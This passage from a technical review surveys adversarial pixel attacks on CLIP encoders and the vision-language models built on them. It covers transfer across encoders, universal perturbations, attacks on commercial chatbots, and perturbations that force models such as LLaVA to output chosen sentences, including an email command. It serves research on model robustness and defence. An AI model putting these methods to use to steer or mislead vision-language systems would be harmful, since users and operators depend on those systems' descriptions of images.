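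The idea is still conjecture for CLIP. Its hundreds of millions of captioned training pictures could contain more of these faint patterns than ImageNet does, but testing this would mean repeating the relabelling experiment with CLIP. Faint photographic textures also can't fully explain CLIP's fragility, because attacks succeed just as well on drawings, which lack most of those textures.

### High input dimension

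With 150,528 pixel values to change, an attacker can add up many tiny effects, as the calculation behind FGSM shows. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) credit a version of this idea to Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Others have argued that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes adversarial examples hard to avoid.

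Larger pictures aren't necessarily easier to attack, because more pixels help the attacker only if each pixel keeps its influence. Suppose we double a picture's width and height by copying every pixel into a block of four, and the network averages each block. Each copy then has a quarter of the original pixel's influence, so the sum of the absolute gradients is unchanged and so is the smallest harmful change.

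The high dimension of the input probably explains why an imperceptible change can be enough to alter a network's prediction, but it can't explain why CLIP is easier to attack than another network with the same input size. CLIP's ResNet-50 and the supervised ResNet-50 normally take images of the same size, yet their median minimum perturbations on ImageNet differ tenfold. Adversarial training also makes a network far more robust without reducing the number of pixels.

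### Many concepts in one embedding

A newer explanation starts from how networks store concepts. Suppose a network represents each concept as a direction in its embedding space, and how far an embedding extends in that direction gives the amount of the concept. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Networks appear to store more than d concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition.

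Let $v_i$ be the direction of concept i and $a_i$ its amount in a given image. Reading concept j from the embedding h then gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It is usually small because an ordinary picture contains few concepts. But if an attacker activates 1,000 other concepts by 0.01 each, every one overlaps with the target by 0.05, and all the signs agree, the interference is 0.5. With random signs, it would typically be about 0.016.

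Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the right answer after every attack, so they could distinguish real mistakes from cases where the attack had changed the right answer. In networks with fewer dimensions than classes, the perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. All 1,000 attacks failed on networks with one dimension per class.

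Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They found that networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. When that layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Interference between class directions in the last layer therefore can't be the main weakness of those wider networks, though interference in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition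 is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis studied existing ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a layer's output into a larger set of rarely active features. The autoencoders reconstructed outputs more accurately for the adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A PGD attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but nobody has yet directly changed the amount of superposition in a network of this kind and measured the effect on its robustness.

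No one seems to have run such tests on CLIP, but Crabbé and colleagues counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts each direction in an encoder's embedding could detect. The averages ranged from 3 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 for a ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, and CLIP encoders detected more distinct concepts overall than supervised ones. These results would fit the idea that crowding makes CLIP more fragile than supervised networks.

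The comparison among CLIP encoders fits the interference theory less well. OpenAI's ResNet-50 had the fewest concepts per direction, but it was the easiest to attack of the six CLIP encoders that Wang and colleagues tested. This doesn't refute the theory, because a count of concepts measures interference only indirectly, but the theory needs a better test on CLIP before we can use it to explain the encoder's fragility. The number of concepts also doesn't explain CLIP's success with sketches, since some of the CLIP models trained on ImageNet's captioned images detected about as many concepts as the robust ones.

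### Is sensitivity the price of expressiveness?

An encoder that distinguishes thousands of kinds of objects has to respond to small details, so its sensitivity may be unavoidable. Xing and colleagues call CLIP's encoder highly expressive and speculate that this expressiveness could also help undo an attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network must give up the extra capacity that superposition provides.

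Some results suggest this. Under pixel changes of up to 1/255, CLIP kept some accuracy on two datasets of plainly different objects but almost none on aircraft and car models, which differ only in details. Adversarial fine-tuning also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. But OpenAI's ResNets show the opposite pattern. The 50x16 is more accurate than the ResNet-50 on every natural shift that Wang and colleagues tested, and it also takes a change more than twice as large to make it fail.

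Telling images apart doesn't by itself require anything like CLIP's sensitivity. If any two photographs of different aircraft models differ by at least 50/255 in some pixel value, a classifier could in principle be right about every image within 24/255 of each photograph, because those regions would not overlap. On ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-B/16 typically fails after a change of about 0.23/255, roughly a hundred times smaller. It is unclear whether a network could learn such a robust classifier from a realistic amount of data. A trade-off between distinguishing similar images and resisting small pixel changes may therefore exist for the networks we know how to train, but as a general law it is conjecture.

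### Does one kind of robustness cost the other?

The four OpenAI ResNets that Wang and colleagues tested show no sign of a trade-off between robustness to sketches and robustness to tiny pixel changes, although comparing CLIP with supervised networks suggests one. CLIP's ResNet-50 beats the supervised one by 25 points on ImageNet-R but fails after a pixel change a tenth as large. Among the four OpenAI ResNets, which trained on the same data, both kinds of robustness improve together. From the ResNet-50 to the 50x16, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 60.5% to 79.2%, and the median minimum perturbation more than doubles. Higher accuracy on unaltered images accounts for some of that rise.

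With more pretraining data, Google's supervised ViT-B/16 transformer became better at recognizing renditions but easier to attack, while ViT-L/16 improved on both. These results are inconsistent with a fixed trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

Adversarial fine-tuning tends to lower CLIP's accuracy on natural shifts, which is the best evidence that gaining robustness to attacks reduces robustness to these shifts. But fine-tuning also fits the encoder to a much narrower set of images than it was first trained on, and that alone could make it worse at sketches. Separating the two effects would require a second copy of CLIP, fine-tuned on the same images for the same time but without the attacks.

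## Do attacks on one encoder work on others?

An attack computed on one CLIP encoder often works on others if the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 12/255 or 16/255. Computing the attack on several encoders at once makes it work on others even more often. When the allowed change is smaller, an attack computed on a single encoder frequently fails on encoders of a different design.

Transfer matters most for commercial systems, because few outsiders can get the weights. In 2026, attacks computed on public encoders misled leading commercial models most of the time.

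### How closely must two encoders agree?

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) ties transfer to the gradients of the two models. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the attacker's substitute encoder and h the gradient on the victim, the model under attack. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that suits the substitute changes the victim's loss by roughly

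$$\varepsilon\sum_i h_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$$

If the victim's gradient values are all equally large and a fraction q of the signs agree, the transferred perturbation has 2q − 1 times the effect of a direct attack of the same size. A direct attack on CLIP's ViT-B/32 typically needs a perturbation of about 0.2/255. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 has 80 times that much, so agreement on 50.6% of the signs would be enough. With a budget of 1/255, the attacker would need 60%. The linear approximation is poor over changes as large as 16/255, so real attacks need more agreement than this, but the calculation shows why a larger budget helps transfer so much.

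### Transfer between CLIP models

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that a handful of encoders account for most downloads, so an attacker can often guess which one a system uses. To test what happens when the guess is wrong, they used three OpenAI encoders and five trained on LAION data, including two ConvNeXts. They ran an embedding attack at 16/255 on one or more encoders and measured the average accuracy of the other CLIP encoders on 100 ImageNet classes. Without an attack, the eight encoders scored between 83% and 91%.

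| Attack computed on | Average accuracy of the other CLIP encoders |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 51.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 46.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.0% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 40.6% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 30.2% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 26.6% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 | 15.3% |
| The same two and DINOv2 | 10.4% |

Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that larger encoders make better substitutes. LAION's three encoders fit that idea, but OpenAI's largest encoder was the worst substitute of all.

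Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. On photographs of pet breeds, an attack computed on LAION's ViT-L/14 cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 93.0% to 11.4%, while an attack computed on OpenAI's encoder left LAION's at 52.8%. Similarity between the encoders can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. Perhaps the attack, which took only 20 steps, worked poorly on OpenAI's encoder. Attacked directly, that encoder kept 7.0% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for LAION's.

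Using several encoders to craft an attack helps it transfer because each encoder's gradient has a part shared with the others and a part specific to that encoder. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging the gradients of k encoders shrinks those parts by a factor of about √k and leaves the shared part intact.

### One pattern for every picture

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works when added to almost any picture. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the idea to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used it against image classifiers. A universal perturbation is harder to find because the same pixel changes have to work on very different pictures, but the attacker has to compute it only once.

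The X-Transfer attack of Huang and colleagues looks for a pattern δ that works across pictures and encoders together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(\phi_j(x+\delta),\phi_j(x)\big)\right]$$

The budget is 12/255. The search space contains 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders, and using all of them at every step would be slow. At each step, the attack therefore picks only the k encoders with the highest scores, where k is 4, 8 or 16 depending on the search space. The score of encoder j is

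$$R_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

$R_j$ is a running average of the similarity between original and altered embeddings, so it is high for encoders that the pattern has barely affected. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen, where $n_j$ is the number of times it has chosen encoder j and n is the total number of choices. The attack then changes δ by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity, clips δ to the budget, and repeats with new ImageNet pictures.

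Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders outside the search spaces, including SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models, and on four vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that receive images through a vision encoder. They define success as the share of its original score that the attacked model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 30% counts as 50% success. For the VLMs, the score measures agreement with human captions.

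| Encoders in the search space | Nine CLIP encoders, average of eight datasets | Nine CLIP encoders, ImageNet | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 39.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 53.3% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% |

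The best earlier universal perturbation had an average success rate of 51.6% on the eight datasets. Going from one encoder to 16 raised the average by 20.8 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 4.4 points, and from 32 to 64 only 2.0. On CIFAR-10, success reached 87.6%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled most of the altered pictures "ship", which is the correct label for about a tenth of them, so 87.6% is close to the ceiling of about 90% for this kind of pattern.

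Variety among the encoders seems to contribute far more to X-Transfer's success than the score that guides the choice of encoders, though Huang and colleagues credit most of the success to that score. In their own comparison, choosing at random from the 16 encoders gave 66.9%, which is 18.5 points more than a single encoder and only 2.3 points less than the guided choice.

The victims were also less unfamiliar than "unseen" suggests. The search spaces exclude the nine test encoders but contain close relatives of several. The largest one, for example, adds a near relative of the EVA-CLIP encoder inside BLIP-2, which may be part of the reason that success on BLIP-2 rose by 11 points at that stage. (MiniGPT-4 contains the same encoder and was much less affected, so the rest of a VLM matters too.)

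X-Transfer can also make encoders match images to a text the attacker chooses. When Huang and colleagues added that text to the list of classes, the nine encoders picked it for 75.8% of images with 16 encoders in the attack's search space and 80.4% with 64. The attack was less effective at steering the VLMs, whose captions averaged only about 10 to 18 on a word-overlap scale where identical text scores 100. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the VLMs' answers as closely matching the chosen text.

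At least one universal attack is stronger than X-Transfer on some systems. *LAMP* (2026) reports a success rate of 72.6% for its own perturbation, compared with 23.2% for X-Transfer, against captioning by Mantis-CLIP, a VLM built to handle several images at once.

### Shared data, design or features?

An attack can transfer between encoders trained on different data or with different objectives. OpenAI's and LAION's encoders were trained on separately collected data, and DINOv2 was trained without any text. An attack that Inkawhich and colleagues computed on two LAION encoders left a large DINOv2 with 38.1% accuracy on the pet photographs. The same attack left Meta's SWAG, which is trained with hashtags, with 11.0%, about as low as an attack computed on a smaller SWAG model. Inkawhich and colleagues take this as a sign that different training methods produce similar features.

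The universal patterns support that explanation. Many of those from X-Transfer look like buildings mixed with fragments of text. When Huang and colleagues used four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images, the patterns looked like aerial views instead, even when computed on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The patterns therefore seem to reflect what the encoders learned more than the images used to compute them. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical CLIP models on unrelated image collections and check whether attacks made on one work on the other, but no one seems to have done this.

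Network design probably also affects whether an attack transfers. X-Transfer patterns computed on CLIP's older ResNet design worked poorly against vision transformers, while patterns computed on transformers worked against ResNets. But the ResNets in the search spaces had trained on only about 12 to 15 million image-text pairs, and most of the transformers on hundreds of millions or billions, so either network design or the amount of training data could explain the result.

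Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that attacks also transfer poorly because encoders rely on different parts of a picture. They ranked image patches by importance to each encoder, took the top fifth for each, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 0.095 between SigLIP and a smaller CLIP, close to the 0.11 or so expected from two random selections. A perturbation concentrated on patches that matter to one encoder may therefore miss those that matter to another.

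They address this by concentrating the perturbation on whatever a caption of the picture mentions. This raised the success rate on every open VLM they tested except one, where it was already 99.8%. However, their stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. Their formula lets a pixel with twice the average importance change by 14.4/255, so part of the gain may come from allowing larger changes to the most important pixels.

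### Where transfer fails

Zhang and colleagues computed this attack using only CLIP's ViT-L/14. When they applied it to OpenFlamingo, which contains that encoder, 99.8% of captions no longer matched the image. For Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, BLIP-2 and Kimi-VL, which have other encoders, only 33% to 41% of captions no longer matched.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, found a similar drop in a preliminary test. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP's ViT-L/14, 52% on an EVA-CLIP model, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, the encoder family used in InternVL.

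Even a visible patch can fail to transfer to other encoders. In *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024) trained a 64-by-64-pixel patch to make a CLIP ViT-B/16 answer "cake". It worked on 81% of pictures with that encoder, 39% with a ViT-L/14 and 21% with SigLIP. An ordinary sticker of a cake fooled SigLIP 15% of the time, so the trained patch had lost most of its advantage. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patches on infrared images. Those computed on OpenAI's encoder succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder, but averaged only 31% to 51% across the models attacked.

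Attacks transfer even less well when the budget is small, as *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes for universal attacks. When Inkawhich and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings, the altered images separated completely from the ordinary ones at 8/255 in the encoder they had attacked, but complete separation in a different encoder required 16/255. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses this weak transfer as a possible defence. It found that an ordinary CLIP can still recognise many images attacked on a CLIP of another design, and so can ALIGN, a separate image-text model from Google.

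A failed transfer doesn't mean that the victim is robust, however, since the same encoder usually fails completely under a direct attack.

### Commercial models

Attacks on commercial models have improved quickly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to make models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe one picture as if it were another, the target. The team made the altered pictures using five public models, including three CLIP encoders and DINOv2, and changed no pixel value by more than 16/255. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged the model's descriptions of the altered and target pictures sufficiently alike.

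The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, tested on 1,000 pairs of pictures. Seven earlier attacks averaged between 0.1% and 58.9% on the same models. The judge rarely mistakes unrelated pictures for similar ones, since it counted only 0.1% of the weakest attack's attempts as successes. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models, and the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time, with rates from 56% to 81% across models. The two strongest earlier attacks averaged 42% and 45% on these models.

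Two changes accounted for much of the improvement. The attack matches parts of the two pictures as well as their overall embeddings, and it computes the perturbation over versions of the picture with different brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test, removing either change lowered success by 16 to 18 points. Varying the brightness and colour balance probably makes the perturbation depend less on the exact pixel values one encoder receives.

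Making a model give any wrong description is easier than making it give a specific one. Zhang and colleagues computed their attack on three CLIP encoders, and it succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 81.7% on GPT-5.4 and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of three commercial chatbots. All three described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. With an altered picture of a bird, their descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples show that an altered picture can still affect a chatbot's description after whatever processing the website applies to uploads, but they were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

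## How does the weakness pass into vision-language models?

In a vision-language model, the language model receives vectors that the vision encoder computes from the picture, not the picture itself. An attack that changes those vectors can therefore change what the language model describes. The output is often a fluent sentence that shows no sign of the error. In an example from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, a perturbation of 2/255 made LLaVA caption a picture of a crane lifting concrete as a man in camouflage sitting on a lawn mower.

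### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5 connects CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to Vicuna, a language model derived from Meta's Llama, through a small network called a projection layer. It answers a question about a picture in three steps:

1. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (256 of them for an input of 224 by 224) and computes a vector for each, plus the class token.
2. The projection layer converts each patch vector to the size of the vectors that Vicuna uses for words. LLaVA doesn't use the class token.
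3. Vicuna receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the user's question, and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

With z for the patch vectors, m for the converted ones and q for the question, the probability of an answer y is

$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{i}p(y_i\mid y_{<i},\,m,\,q),\qquad m=P(z),\quad z=\phi_V(x)$$

OpenFlamingo uses the same encoder with a different language model, MPT, which accesses the visual vectors through extra layers instead of processing them like words. Both systems use CLIP's weights unchanged.

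A projection layer could in principle filter out the damage. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove that a linear one can't if its smallest singular value σ is above zero, because then

$$\|\Delta m\|\ge\sigma\,\|\Delta z\|$$

Any change to the patch vectors must therefore change what the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5's projection layer isn't purely linear, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The bound also doesn't establish whether the answer will change. Mei and colleagues also measured the vectors before and after projection, and the attack's effect on both grew with the budget.

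### Two points of attack

An attacker can run an embedding attack on the encoder alone, or pull the patch vectors towards those of another picture. Both methods need only the encoder's weights. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports that the encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in four open VLMs. On one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

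The other target is the probability of the final text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for an answer of T tokens as

$$L(\delta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,q\big)$$

The attacker can spoil a correct answer by setting y to that answer and raising L, or force a particular sentence by setting y to that sentence and lowering L. In both cases the gradient runs back through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the pixels.

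Each term in the sum assumes that the earlier tokens of y are already in place, which is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text on its own, it may choose a different first token and never produce the rest of y, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the text probabilities of LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, using 500 images from each of four datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the short word sequences that a model's caption shares with several written by people. Sequences that are rare in the dataset get more weight, so matching "giraffe" adds more to the score than matching "standing in a". Good models can score above 100, since CIDEr isn't a percentage. The measure for questions is accuracy against human answers.

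| Test | OpenFlamingo, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | LLaVA, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 60.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 48.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TextVQA, questions about text in the picture | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

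For captions, the attack runs 100 steps of APGD against each of the five human captions in turn, and stops on an image once its score is low enough. A final, more precise run starts from the best perturbation so far. For questions, the attack targets the five most common human answers, then tries to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word".

Those last attempts help explain the 0.0% on VQAv2, where many questions have a yes-or-no answer. On such questions, as with PCAM's two classes, accuracy can fall below chance only if the attack steers the model toward wrong answers.

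Attacking the encoder alone does nearly as much damage to captions but less to answers. Mei and colleagues pushed CLIP's patch vectors away from their original values without using any caption, question or language model. At 4/255, the average COCO captioning score of OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA fell from 104.8 to 5.8. On VQAv2, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA still answered 38.4% of questions correctly.

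Mei and colleagues suggest that the models rely less on the picture when answering questions than when writing captions. LLaVA's average attention to the image vectors was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for answers, and it gave more attention to the user's instruction when answering. That difference is small, and lucky guesses may explain more of the remaining accuracy, because an attack that only scrambles the encoder's output doesn't prevent them.

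The damage also depends on which of the encoder's outputs is attacked. At 2/255, attacking the class token lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 43.6, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 10.8. An attack built for zero-shot classification, which uses the class token, may therefore overstate a VLM's robustness.

### Exact sentences and weak attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write six sentences they had chosen, including false financial advice, an insult and a command for sending an email. They altered 25 pictures for each sentence and counted an attempt as a success only if the output contained the exact sentence. All 150 attempts succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255.

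These attacks ran APGD for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps at 2/255, 89 of the 150 attempts (59.3%) succeeded, ranging from 7 of 25 for the email command to all 25 for the insult. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough every time, perhaps because a larger budget contains many more perturbations that work.

Short attacks have made LLaVA look much safer than this. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with five steps of PGD at 2/255, and the model's accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 87.4% to 80.4%. Their scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it matched any one of the human answers, even in part. The attack was also weak, since LLaVA still scored 51.4% at 255/255, a limit that lets an attacker replace the picture with any other.

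Fox and colleagues found a smaller drop for Llama 3.2 Vision at most budgets. But the model scored 42.8% on unaltered images, compared with the 75.2% Meta had reported, so the smaller drop is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

Even 100 steps of a good attack can overstate a model's robustness if the attack targets only one correct answer. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with CLIP's higher-resolution encoder, which takes 336-by-336-pixel images. At 8/255, APGD against one human answer left 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2, while the fuller series of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues designed reduced it to zero.

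### Same encoder, different language model

Schlarmann and colleagues took the COCO pictures they had altered for OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA, then did the reverse. The scores are CIDEr:

| Pictures altered for | OpenFlamingo's captions | LLaVA's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA | 8.3 | 3.1 |

Most of the attacks' effect carried over to a system with a different language model and a different way of connecting it to the encoder, even though the attacks were computed through the whole of one model and could have exploited quirks of its language model. Both systems use CLIP's ViT-L/14 as their encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced it with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, the same images did little harm to either system.

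Mei and colleagues instead compared models whose encoders differ. They computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 16/255, four times the budget in the table above. On COCO, mPLUG-Owl2, which has its own encoder, fell only from 132.3 to 124.9, and Qwen-VL, which has a much larger CLIP, fell from 138.5 to 131.2. But MiniGPT-4, which uses the encoder from BLIP-2, lost over 40% of its score.

Together, these results are strong evidence that most of the weakness in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo comes from the encoder. The language model also has some influence, since LLaVA scored 25.5 on images altered to attack OpenFlamingo but 3.1 on images altered to attack LLaVA.

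### Do current models share the weakness?

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo date from 2023. Developers of newer models often train the encoder further, which makes perturbations computed on the public version less useful. An attacker who has the new weights can still compute perturbations on them.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) directly attacks two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-VL, which has a SigLIP 2 encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL, which has an encoder of its own design. The attack takes a source picture, say of a dog, and a target picture, say of a cat. It changes the source's pixels until each visual vector entering the language model resembles the target's vector at the same position. In Qwen3-VL, visual vectors enter the language model at four places, and the attack matches the vectors at all four.

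For complete replacement, the model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the source was there. The three questions were separate. Across 469 pairs of pictures, the results were:

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement | Qwen3-VL, confirms target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
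| 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 64.4% |

These figures don't show that the Qwen models are more robust than LLaVA, because replacing one object with another across several questions is a different task from producing one sentence or spoiling a caption. In many of the failures, the model still confirmed that the target was present. Some answers merged the two pictures into one scene. In one example, the target's cat was lying on the source's stone steps.

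Zhang and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-VL's text probabilities. The rate of complete replacement stayed near 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, whereas the attack on the visual vectors reached 72% at 16/255. The text attack was optimized to make the model describe the target in reply to one question, and its loss had no term for removing the source. It did well on that question but poorly when the model had to deny that the source was present. An attacker who wants exact words therefore needs to target the text probabilities, while one who wants consistent answers to many questions does better by targeting the visual vectors.

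Video was easier to attack than still images. At 1/255, the attack on Qwen3-VL's visual vectors achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of video pairs. Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the frames the model samples, and they didn't test whether the changes survive compression.

Zini and colleagues tested four smaller models at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. An attack on the encoder alone changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time for all four, as judged by another language model. Making the description match a randomly chosen second picture was much harder:

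| Model | Any wrong description | Description of the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Phi-3.5-Vision fails almost every time under the untargeted attack, so its encoder is clearly not stable. Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to targeted attacks, but the 50-step targeted attack's 2.0% success rate may only mean that the attack was bad at steering the model.

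Some developers combine encoders, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, paired DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP in LLaVA-style models. They perturbed only the image sent to DINOv2, by up to 8/255, and gave the other encoder a clean copy. The COCO score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0 with CLIP as the partner, and from 125.9 to 25.2 with SigLIP. The clean copy gave little protection, presumably because the language model had not been trained to ignore a faulty encoder. A real attacker would normally have to send the same altered image to both encoders, but could compute the perturbation against both at once.

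**Higher resolution.** Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared input sizes, again at 8/255. With CLIP, going from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised the COCO score under attack from 6.3 to 12.5, but with SigLIP, going from 224 to 384 lowered it from 7.3 to 6.9. All four scores are very low. Malik and colleagues' stronger attack brought the 336-pixel CLIP version down to 1.6, so the apparent gain may only reflect a weak attack in the first study.

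Many current VLMs, including the InternVL family, split large images into tiles and encode each tile separately. There seem to be no direct tests of whether tiling helps against pixel attacks and no white-box tests of InternVL, and the transfer results on InternVL3 don't fill this gap. There is little reason to expect much protection from tiling, because an attacker can alter every tile and compute gradients through the resizing and splitting. Zhang and colleagues already computed their perturbations through each model's full image preprocessing.

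### How much of the fault lies in the language model?

A bigger or different language model doesn't reliably help. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues replaced LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one, the COCO score under attack fell from 12.5 to 7.0, though accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 26.7% to 33.6%. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also found VLMs vulnerable regardless of which language model they used.

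Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP and trained the projection layer and language model on attacked images to make them robust. The average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and under the strongest attack both captions and answers still scored zero. If the language model could recover the right answer from the damaged vectors, this training should have helped it do so.

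Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue instead that an attack's success depends largely on the language model. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16/255 on 200 photographs, with "A coconut." as the target caption, and classed 38 images as susceptible and 153 as resistant. They then converted the model's internal vectors into rankings of its 152,064 vocabulary entries and tracked the rank of "coconut".

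Where the visual vectors enter the language model, the attack had moved the word up an average of 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than normal for susceptible images, but 1,580 places lower for resistant ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder to a similar degree in both groups, and that the language model then amplifies the error for susceptible images and suppresses it for resistant ones.

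The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. An image counted as resistant if the first stage of the attack, which targeted only the encoder, failed to reach a low enough loss. The difference between the groups may therefore have begun in the encoder. The shift in the susceptible group also shrank, from 5,724 places to 3,754, which doesn't look like amplification.

Arokiaraj and colleagues also report that once the caption had begun with "A", the word "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, with or without the attack. A model that captions pictures has to choose the word after "A" according to the picture, so it is more likely that the picture never reached this calculation than that the rank is an architectural constant, as they claim.

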